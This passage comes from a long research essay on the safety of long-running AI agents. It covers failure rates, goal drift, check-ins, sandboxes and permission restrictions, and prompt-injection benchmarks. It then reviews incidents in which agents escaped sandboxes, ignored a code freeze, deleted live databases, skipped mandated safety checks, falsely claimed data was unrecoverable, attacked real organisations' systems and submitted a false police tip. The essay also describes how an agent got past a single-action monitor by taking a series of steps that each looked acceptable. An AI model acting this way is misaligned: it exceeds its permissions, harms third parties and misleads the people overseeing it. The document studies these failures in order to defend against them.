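In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave up the constant failure rate and accepted a new analysis of METR's data that allows the rate to change. In that analysis, the chance of getting through a task of length *t* is *e*<sup>−(*t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>, where *s* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

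With *k* at 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, instead of 25%. But it does worse on short tasks, and its 99% horizon, the task length it can complete with 99% reliability, drops from a seventieth of the 50% horizon to less than a thousandth. Ord cautions that another curve fits the data about equally well and gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer, so nobody really knows how long that horizon is.

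If the risk of harm, like the risk of failure, fell with every hour an agent survived, that would be an argument against frequent check-ins. If each check-in put the agent back at the start of the curve, halving the interval between them would cause about 32% more problems per hour, because the agent would spend more of its time in the high-risk early period.

But the failure rate may fall only because runs on harder tasks fail early, leaving mostly runs on easier ones. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate of once an hour on one kind of task and once every ten hours on another. With equal numbers of each, the average failure rate starts at 0.55 an hour. After three hours, nearly all the runs still going are on the easier kind, so the average has fallen to 0.16 an hour, although the rate for each task has not changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. METR's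 figures suggest that tasks do differ this much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that in a standard model in which tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted *k* of 0.6 is compatible with any true *k* of 0.6 or higher. The data that persuaded Ord therefore do not rule out a constant rate, or even a steeply rising one.

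Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative, because two attempts at one task succeed or fail together more often when tasks differ more in difficulty. Using METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that rates fall. In a comparison of runs made at different times, the estimates pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in METR's older data and for three of the five that could be tested in the newer data. The newer result is fragile, because none of the leading models in that data showed a rising rate when Zhao used all the runs but only the tasks that METR had timed with people.

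Another statistical check makes a constant failure rate per minute of human time look doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time a human needs rises from two to 30 minutes. With a constant rate, a 30-minute task would be much riskier than a two-minute one, since it contains 15 times as many minutes in which to fail.

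### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao's estimates for METR's data also assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each step multiplies the last result by one number and adds another. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted each of 100 problems eight times at each length.

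The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when those steps were the whole problem, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. In a repeat of the experiment with slightly different settings, it went wrong on steps 19 to 24 about 2% of the time in the short version and 13% in the long one. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, was better at the task, so Zhao compared 48 steps with 96. Its success on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points in the longer version.

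The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on the first model and about half on the second. For Qwen3-8B, they added only 144 tokens (words or fragments of words). *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models also did worse as their input grew, even when the extra material was blank space. An agent's input grows with every file it reads and every command it runs, so a long run could reduce its accuracy in the same way.

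In Zhao's experiment, though, the long input was there from the start. That makes a long task harder throughout, but it doesn't show that the error rate rises during the run. Zhao checked for this separately and found that, for at least some of the problems, errors accumulated faster in the second half of the longer runs than in the first.

The most useful result for setting check-ins came when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem. Its error rate returned to roughly what it had been on short problems. A good check-in would work the same way, with a reviewer confirming the work so far and the agent continuing from there with less to read. But confirming one number is much easier than confirming a half-finished billing system, and neither model was working as an agent.

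### Errors, forgotten instructions and drift

An early mistake can make later ones more likely, partly because later work depends on it. If the billing agent wrongly decides that the payment provider is sending everything twice, every edit based on that conclusion will be wrong too, however competently the agent writes it.

The second problem is that a model may imitate past errors in its own record. Sinha and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), had models look up values and keep a running total over many turns, and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Most coding agents now reason this way, so imitation of past errors is probably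 a smaller danger than it was. Reasoning doesn't remove the first problem, because the agent may have no reason to doubt its diagnosis.

Agents can also lose track of the user's instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. In the invoice example, the engineer might say at the start that the agent must not contact customers. Six hours and hundreds of files later, the agent may no longer give that instruction much weight. OpenAI reports, without giving figures, that training a model specifically to retain instructions kept it aligned through longer runs.

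*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, found that every agent they tested drifted more in long runs when something in its surroundings pushed it towards another goal. Their runs exceeded 100,000 tokens. They suspected that agents increasingly continue earlier patterns as a run goes on.

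*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, is more encouraging about agents' own behaviour. The agents were told to maximise profit at a fictional hedge fund, while messages and news pressed them to favour companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed practically no drift over 30 steps.

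However, several of the newer models went wrong when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. In one version, GPT-4o-mini had to cut emissions for a set period and then return to maximising profit. It didn't switch back, and a newer model inherited the session. Two of the newer models reliably returned to the assigned goal within ten steps of taking over when the emissions period had lasted 16 steps, but only GPT-5.1 did when it had lasted 32. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old holdings.

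A reviewer who checks only the latest output and tells the agent to carry on leaves the whole history in place, including any bad pattern in it. Even changing the instructions may not be enough. When Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a session) after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. The researchers didn't announce the change, and a reviewer who openly corrected the agent might do better. Starting a fresh session from confirmed work would be safer still, though the agent would lose anything it had learned and not written down.

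These were simulations with ten runs per condition, and Menon and colleagues report that the effect depended strongly on the setting. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI has given the most direct account of an agent that became dangerous because it kept running. The company had built a general-purpose model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI then let some staff use the model under monitoring. In July 2026, it reported that it had paused access after the model took unwanted actions of kinds that the company's existing tests, designed for shorter runs, had not caught.

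Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit a technical barrier, but this model often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it acted outside its sandbox after about an hour of attempts.

A half-hour test would have recorded no breach. The rate of this kind of failure is close to zero until the agent meets an obstacle, and then depends on how many attempts the agent makes and how much it learns from each. A check-in after 30 minutes could still have caught the problem before it did any harm, because the record would have contained half an hour of the agent's attempts at something it was not supposed to do.

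Before restoring limited access, OpenAI made four changes:

- it turned the incidents into new tests;
- it trained the model to retain instructions and to take fewer unrequested actions;
- it gave users a better view of what a long session had done;
- it added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it.

When OpenAI replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One was a command to end every process that the agent had permission to stop, which timed out before it could run. The same command might have been more serious on a company's live billing server. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the first several weeks after access resumed.

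It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from run length alone, because the new model was also more capable and more persistent than its predecessors. OpenAI also doesn't report how many runs there were, how often they went wrong, or when in the run the trouble started. The account is good evidence that short tests miss some failures, but it doesn't establish that the average risk per hour rises as a run continues.

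### What a review of the whole run adds

OpenAI's monitor addresses a weakness in the automated reviewers that judge one action at a time. Suppose the company lets the billing agent refund up to $50 without approval. The agent concludes that 2,000 customers have paid twice and refunds each of them $40. Each refund is within the limit, but together they cost $80,000. If the customers were invoiced twice but paid only once, the company has given that money away.

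A reviewer who reads the whole run can add up the refunds and ask what evidence supports them. The reviewer can also compare what the agent is doing now with what the engineer originally asked for, notice that it dropped an instruction, or count its attempts at something it wasn't allowed to do. OpenAI describes a case in which its model got past a check on single actions by taking a series of steps that could each look acceptable. It concluded that a monitor also has to assess what outcome the sequence is working towards.

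In the model of costs and harms, this monitor is a frequent check-in that takes no human time unless it raises an alarm. An alarm pauses the run, and the user decides whether to continue. False alarms are therefore the main drawback. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt less, but has not published its catch rate or false-block rate.

Timing limits what the monitor can prevent. One that notices the refunds after the thousandth has saved only half the money.

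Reviewing the whole run also takes more work as the run gets longer. If a reviewer rereads everything at each hourly check-in, the eight reviews of an eight-hour run cover 36 hours of record. Reading only the latest hour each time would cover eight, but a problem that builds slowly would be easier to miss. A compromise is to read the latest hour with a summary of the earlier ones, provided the summary keeps the details that later turn out to matter. If the monitor is a language model, it may also be less accurate on long records, as the models in Zhao's experiment were on long inputs.

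### Do better models make long runs safer?

As models have improved, people have let them run longer and got better results. On Ord's reading of the data, newer models fail less often at every point in a task, but the shape of the curve has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues read the records of failed runs and found that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat the failed action. The newer models that Menon and colleagues tested resisted pressure that had made an older one drift. Reasoning removed the self-imitation that Sinha and colleagues had found.

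Improvement in agents could easily outweigh a moderate rise in the problem rate during a run. If the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the failure rate is constant within a task, the failure rate per hour of human work falls about tenfold in a year. If harmful problems became rarer at the same pace, the best interval between check-ins, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the problem rate, would roughly triple. With a constant problem rate during the run, eight hours with next year's agent would then carry about 80% of the risk of one hour with this year's. If the risk instead rose steadily until the last hour was three times as dangerous as the first, those eight hours would carry about as much risk as 1.6 hours with this year's agent.

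There are two reasons to expect a smaller improvement than that. First, agents may also get faster. An agent that does twice as much work in an hour has twice as many chances to go wrong, so a tenfold improvement per unit of work would be only fivefold per hour. Second, and more importantly, harm may not fall in proportion to failures. Greater skill makes honest mistakes rarer, but OpenAI's model did new kinds of damage because it was good enough to keep going where earlier models gave up. No published study has measured how often agents cause harm in each successive hour of real, unattended work.

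A company could measure this for its own agents with a version of Zhao's experiment. It would need tasks that it can safely repeat, each with a midpoint at which an engineer can confirm the work. Half the runs would continue past the midpoint, and the other half would restart there in a fresh session. If the restarted runs had fewer problems in the second half, the company should check more often than the constant-rate formula suggests, and restart the agent at each check.

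## What restricting actions prevents and what work it blocks

A restriction works as well in the eighth hour of a run as in the first, and it does not depend on anyone's attention. It hinders work differently from a check-in, because the agent either cannot do part of its job or has to find a slower way to do it. Under *least privilege*, a long-standing rule in computer security, a program should have only the access its task requires. The rule is harder to follow for an agent than for ordinary software because the access a task requires may not be clear at the start. For example, the engineer who asks about the duplicate invoices does not yet know which systems the fix will involve.

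### Read-only access and sandboxes

The coarsest restriction is read-only access. Microsoft offers it for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, and suggests it for agents that only monitor. With read-only access, the billing agent could find out why customers receive two invoices, but an engineer would have to fix the problem. The agent could not delete the customer database, but it might still leak its contents.

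A sandbox lets the agent make changes only in certain places. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the one in Claude Code, which relies on operating system features. Suppose the billing agent uses it to run the project's tests. The command starts with limits on which files and network connections it can use, and every script or program it launches inherits them. The tests read the billing code and write a results file in the project folder, which the sandbox allows. Then one test tries to change a settings file elsewhere on the engineer's computer. The operating system blocks the change, and the agent gets an ordinary error message.

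Next, the tests need a software package from the internet. Network requests can leave the sandbox only through a proxy, a program outside it that forwards them. The package site is on the proxy's list of allowed addresses, so the download goes ahead. A library in the package then tries to contact an address that is not on the list, and the proxy prompts the engineer to allow or refuse the connection, the only interruption in the whole sequence.

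A sandbox needs both file isolation and network isolation. If it limited only file changes, a prompt injection could make the agent read the engineer's login keys and send them to an attacker. If it limited only network access, an agent that could change any file on the computer could escape the sandbox and go online.

A sandbox also restricts only what runs inside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's own file-editing tools or its connections to other software, so it is not enough for fully unattended runs. Anthropic tells users who turn off approval prompts to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar wrapper.

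Stronger boundaries slow the computer down, but not by much. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) route everything the agent sends or stores through a separate virtual machine. This slowed file access and small network messages by less than 15%. It also cut network bandwidth by half or more, which they expect to matter little for typical tasks.

### What the 84% figure measures

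Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This figure measures how many interruptions were saved. It doesn't measure how much harm was prevented, since a sandbox that allowed every action would eliminate the prompts entirely.

The saving is still worthwhile. At the earlier estimate of 56 cents per prompt, for eight seconds of an engineer's and an agent's time, seeing 16 prompts instead of 100 saves a user about $47. The user also gives up little protection, since the testers in Anthropic's later experiment approved most dangerous commands. They refused less often as they saw more prompts, so a user who sees only 16 may judge those better.

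Whether the sandbox stops a harmful command among the other 84 depends on its boundary. It would probably block one that sent customer data to a stranger, but a bad edit to the billing code would now run without anyone checking it. Anthropic gives no figures for either kind.

### Credentials, narrow tools and permissions for each task

A sandbox is less useful if the agent's credentials are inside it. The billing agent has to reach GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and anyone who stole its GitHub credential could use it to get in too. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic keeps the real credential in a proxy outside the sandbox, so the agent can use it but cannot copy it. The agent has a substitute that works only with that proxy. When the agent uploads code, the proxy checks that the upload is going to the right branch and then attaches the real credential.

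Command-line access lets an agent do almost anything the computer can do. A narrow tool does one job, such as replacing the body of a named function or looking up one customer's invoices. A company that knows roughly what jobs will come up can restrict an agent to such tools.

Per-task permissions are even finer. *Progent*, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), has a language model read the user's request and write a list of the tools the agent may call and the values it may pass to them. An ordinary program then checks every call against the list. For the invoice task, the first list might allow the agent to read the billing code and query the invoice table. Once the agent has found the fault, the model proposes adding permission to edit one file.

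Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's list of allowed tools, but changes that widen it need the engineer's approval. In tests, only 6% of changes widened the list, so the engineer would occasionally be asked to approve a permission instead of constantly being asked to approve actions. An agent following a planted instruction to email the customer list would first have to request a new tool, and that request would stand out.

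Companies combine several of these restrictions. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in a sandbox that is either read-only or limited to the working folders (*Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, 2026). Codex can reach expected network addresses, cannot reach some others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI also lets some harmless commands, such as viewing a server's logs, run outside the sandbox without approval.

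### Microsoft's operations agent

Microsoft has published the fullest account of controlling an agent through the system that runs it instead of through human review. Its engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal wrote it in August 2026, after a year of running Azure SRE Agent in production. They argue that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system.

Four incidents persuaded them to redesign it, none of which involved an attacker:

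- The agent obtained a login credential that its designers had not meant it to have.
- It sent a test image to a free website that extracts text from pictures, because it had no tool for reading images.
- It came across a customer's credential in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and also stored it in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
- It had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When a logging service failed after the third, it shut one down anyway, because it remembered a similar case in which that had been safe.

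In the new design, the program that controls the agent runs separately from the code the agent writes. That code runs in a small virtual machine that can connect only to approved addresses. Tools inside the virtual machine receive placeholders instead of credentials. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination, and a proxy exchanges it for the real credential as the request leaves the virtual machine.

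These restrictions deal with the first two incidents. For the third, Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before the agent reads it. Restrictions are little help with the fourth, because shutting down machines was part of the agent's job. For such cases, Microsoft is building a separate guard that will score each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current.

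In the set-up that Mehta and Agarwal describe, the restrictions currently let the agent investigate on its own, but every change waits for a person and the system blocks deletions. They give no figures for incidents or completed work before and after the restrictions took effect. Microsoft's documentation recommends a locked-down network setting for production but lists unrestricted access as the default, so a customer who changes nothing may get less protection than Mehta and Agarwal's account suggests.

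### Attacks prevented and tasks lost

Most measurements of the effects of restricting permissions come from prompt injection tests. The usual benchmark, AgentDojo, has 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. Researchers plant instructions in the material the agent reads, then count how often the attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes.

In Shi and colleagues' own tests, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little or no loss of completed tasks. In that setup, every request to widen the permissions was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the requests instead, no attack succeeded.

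*AGENTCAP*, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), also checks where sensitive values come from. Before the agent can make a payment, the recipient has to appear in the user's request or another trusted source, not only in a document the agent has read. With GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 33.2% to zero. The task completion rate fell by 7.2 percentage points when there was no attack, but only from 75.7% to 75.0% when there was one, probably because the restrictions also kept attacks from disrupting the user's task.

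Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, using GPT-4o. It stopped about as many attacks as their own system did, but when there was no attack, the agent completed only 68.0% of tasks with Progent, compared with about 81% without restrictions. Progent's lists often allowed only the values the model had predicted, and so blocked legitimate calls. This result is worse than the one Shi and colleagues published, though it comes from researchers with a competing system.

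Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo understates how much work restrictions block. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds. They wrote 60 longer tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require such a change. The material the agent reads in these tasks also contains helpful instructions, such as a request to log in before paying, so the agent cannot ignore every instruction it reads.

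On these tasks, restrictions still stopped nearly all attacks, but they also blocked much of the work. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything from outside, completed no tasks. DRIFT, which also starts with a plan but can revise it, completed a little over half as many tasks as the unrestricted agent.

| Restriction and benchmark | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Points of attack success prevented per point of tasks lost |
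|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTCAP on AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | Down 3.1 points | 13.1 |
| AGENTCAP on AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | Down 7.2 points | 4.6 |
| DRIFT on AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% to 0.8% | Down 23.3 points | 1.6 |
| Progent on AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% to 1.7% | Down 46.7 points | 0.8 |
| CaMeL on AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 37.8% to 0% | Down 53.3 points | 0.7 |

The last column overstates the benefit for a real company because it comes from tests that all contain an attack, while most real tasks do not. If a completed task is worth $100 and a successful attack costs $5,000, AGENTCAP with GPT-5.4 breaks even when about one task in 230 contains an attack. Progent on the open-ended tasks breaks even at one in 39. A company whose agent reads email from strangers might face attacks that often, but one whose agent reads only the company's own code probably would not.

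Both sets of results have weaknesses. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once and did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Li and colleagues mostly tested older models, partly because newer ones have probably trained on common attacks. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, which removes one way a real agent could get a permission it lacks.

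The wording of the rules can matter as much as the decision to have them. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the same software enforced two different policies on AgentDojo. Both kept successful attacks below 1%, so a company that counted only blocked attacks would not notice that the agent completed 62.5% of tasks under one and 33.2% under the other. With only a repeated reminder of the user's request, it completed 83.7%. Similarly, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents a set of mandatory rules under which the agent succeeded as often as it did without protection, while an earlier system that isolated each application lowered the success rate by up to 34%.

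### Narrow tools and ordinary mistakes

Restrictions can also prevent damage when nobody is attacking. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents go beyond a simple request, for instance by changing a function they were only supposed to move or by leaving behind files nobody asked for. It tested two agent frameworks, smolagents and OpenHands, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash.

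Written rules in the prompt changed the average rate of misbehaviour little, from 12.8% to 13.0% in smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% in OpenHands. Do and colleagues then built five narrow tools, such as one that edits only a single function in a file, and had a second model choose the tools and guidelines for each task. Misbehaviour fell to 6.1% in smolagents and 12.3% in OpenHands.

The agents also failed fewer tasks, with the failure rate dropping from 32.1% to 23.9% in smolagents and from 40.1% to 24.8% in OpenHands. If these results hold up, a well-chosen tool can prevent harm without reducing how much work the agent completes, because the agent has fewer ways to go wrong. But the model that judged success agreed with human graders only 72% of the time.

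The choice of tools seems to matter a good deal. When smolagents had all five tools at once, it misbehaved less than before but failed 52.6% of tasks, because it sometimes picked the wrong tool. Narrow tools restrict an agent only if the company removes the general ones. In OpenHands, the general command line and file editor stayed available, so the agent could still make changes that the narrow tools would have prevented.

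### Where the lost work goes

The benchmark results so far show how large the loss is but little about its causes. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) studied the causes in *Permission Denied* by running 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with no restrictions and then under rules like those of a cautious company. Under these rules, the agents could reach only 205 approved internet domains, could write only to a small set of folders, and had no administrator rights.

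Every agent's task completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost of running the models rose by 16% to 167%. The agent with the smallest drop in completion rate had the largest increase in cost, so a company that looks only at completed work could miss most of what the restrictions cost.

Davidovich and colleagues then sorted the tasks by whether a known solution still worked under the restrictions:

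| Kind of task | Number | Completed without restrictions | Completed with restrictions | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual solution still works | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| Only a different solution works | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |
| No solution is possible | 7 | – | None | – |

The drop from 73.8% to 71.8% is small enough to be chance. For these 50 tasks, the restrictions removed access that the agent did not need. The overall loss came from the other 39, where the restrictions blocked actions that were part of the task. In six of the seven impossible tasks, the instructions required the agent to write to a protected folder, and in the seventh it needed a file from a website that was not on the list.

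Much of the extra cost came from workarounds. In a closer study of two tasks, the agent usually responded to a block by building the missing software from source or looking for substitute data. The typical cost tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

Agents ran out of time or produced wrong solutions, but rarely gave up early. Runs that hit the network restriction hit it 10.5 times on average. The researchers had not told the agents about the restrictions. A company that did might avoid some of these wasted attempts.

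In the billing example, the ban on bulk email and deletion saves $24 an hour, so it saves more than it loses if it blocks less than 24% of the agent's work. If the agent never needs either action, the loss is close to zero. If it needs them as often as agents needed the missing access in the 32 affected tasks, it would lose about 22% of its completed work. That is just under the threshold, so the cost of workarounds could easily make the ban lose more than it saves.

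A company can find out in advance which case applies. Davidovich and colleagues did it by replaying known solutions under the restrictions before any agent ran. *Aletheia* (2026) presents a similar method for the permissions a project's instructions request, which is to remove one and check whether the task still passes its tests. The billing company could repeat last month's tasks without permission to delete data. It still would not know what next month's tasks will need, and the method works only for tasks with a reliable test of success.

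People also have to write and maintain the rules, and the benchmarks don't count that time. AGENTCAP needs a description of every tool, the purposes it may serve and the information it can trust. Mistakes are easy to make. In a customer-service example with only eight permissions, a checking program found two conflicting rules that made it impossible to delete a customer record. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network limits block Codex or require approval, and adjusts the settings as needed. The effort is probably lowest for a company whose agents do similar tasks every day, since one set of rules can cover thousands of runs.

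### Harm that restrictions leave

A permission often covers more than the company meant to allow. One reason, according to *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), is that network rules list destinations, while a task needs particular operations at those destinations. A rule that lets the billing agent reach GitHub to download a library could also let it publish the company's code.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) illustrates this trade-off with a coding agent that had to upload a status report. A strict sandbox prevented all observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in another. Allowing uploads to the approved service let the agent do the work again, but it could then upload secrets along with the reports.

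Simple lists can also miss most of the attacks they should block. In *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), lists of permitted commands, files and network hosts blocked 8 of 74 attacks on a coding agent. A system with finer control blocked 58 and referred another 14 to a person. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o to gaps in their rules. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), capable models can find and exploit weaknesses in badly configured sandboxes.

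Even a perfectly enforced rule cannot prevent harm an agent does entirely with permitted actions. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully written attacks made agents misuse their existing access in 90.6% of cases under one agent design and 79.1% under another. Tighter rules reduce such misuse but do not eliminate it. The rules in *NOMOS* (2026) stopped nearly every attack that needed a forbidden action, but some attacks still redirected payments to people the user had paid before.

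The billing agent can cause this kind of harm without an attacker. Its job is to edit the billing code, and any permission that lets it make correct edits also lets it make faulty ones. The company can limit the damage by releasing new code to a quarter of its customers at first, but someone still has to notice that the invoices are wrong.

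## Incidents and which limit would have helped

The example of the billing agent's faulty invoices is hypothetical, but agents have damaged real systems. In five cases between July 2025 and August 2026, the companies involved or major news outlets published enough detail to judge whether a check-in or tighter limits on what the agent could do would have prevented the harm.

### Two deleted databases

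In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported, based on his social media posts, that the agent wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", when it had instructions to do nothing without human approval. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change the live database.

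The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed months of work in seconds and, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. In posts that the news site LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that the built-in rollback had worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. None of these changes makes a person check the agent's work more often.

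In late April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses. Press reports collected by the AI Incident Database say the deletion took nine seconds. Railway, which hosted the database, confirmed the deletion. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* says the agent was working on an unrelated problem and decided that deleting the data was a reasonable step towards fixing it. The agent used a stored credential that gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required.

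PocketOS raised the alarm within minutes but waited more than a day to learn whether it would get the data back. The backups also seemed to be gone. Railway eventually recovered everything.

Customers who deleted data on Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48 hours to programs (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). In the cost model, this turns an irreversible loss into an ongoing problem that a timely check-in can catch. If each check-in catches half of such problems, the chance of rescuing the data is 14% with weekly check-ins, because most deletions become final before anyone looks, and 75% with daily ones. The owner of a live database will notice its loss without any check-in, so the interval matters more for old records that nobody opens for months.

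### A disputed outage at Amazon

In December 2025 an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times, citing four Amazon employees, later reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused it. According to the reports summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, engineers let Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. The interruption reportedly lasted about 13 hours and affected one region in mainland China.

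Amazon confirmed the interruption but blamed misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before every action.

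Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer this explanation. But in both versions, the change went through with more access than it should have had. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval. The only new safeguard mentioned in Amazon's statement is mandatory peer review for access to live systems. So Amazon diagnosed a permissions problem and responded, at least partly, by adding a human check.

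### Tests that reached real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. Each test asked a Claude model to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three, and Anthropic added the fourth in September:

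- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before the package repository removed it.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
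- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so there was time for a check-in, but nobody was watching. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident, and found the first three cases a day later. The earliest of these dated from April. The fourth was from January, and Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed those records. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing.

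In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. On either account, cutting the tests off from the internet as planned would have worked, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all of the incidents. It would have blocked no useful work, since the tests were not supposed to need the internet. Nobody had confirmed that the restriction was in place.

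Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on this one layer of defence. For most tests, it had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The first search covered 141,006 runs, and six of them, about one in 23,500, were part of the incidents. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have missed them all more than half the time.

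Anthropic changed both limits. Cybersecurity tests now run without internet access by default, and partners should verify this before each test. The instructions must state which systems are off limits. A new automated monitor can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each test has a solution, because an agent that cannot complete its task is more likely to look for a way outside the permitted scope. A restriction that makes the task impossible can therefore create some of the danger it is meant to contain, if the boundary has a gap.

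Anthropic also checked which of its reviewers would have stopped the first three incidents. The new monitor reliably catches this behaviour, and auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case because it judged from that reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. A person reading the same record at a check-in might have made the same mistake. These results look somewhat better than they should, because Anthropic built the new monitor in response to the incidents.

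Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, which was standard in its cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. Restricting access does have a drawback here, because a test without the internet is less realistic.

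### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted a form indicating it might have information about a case.

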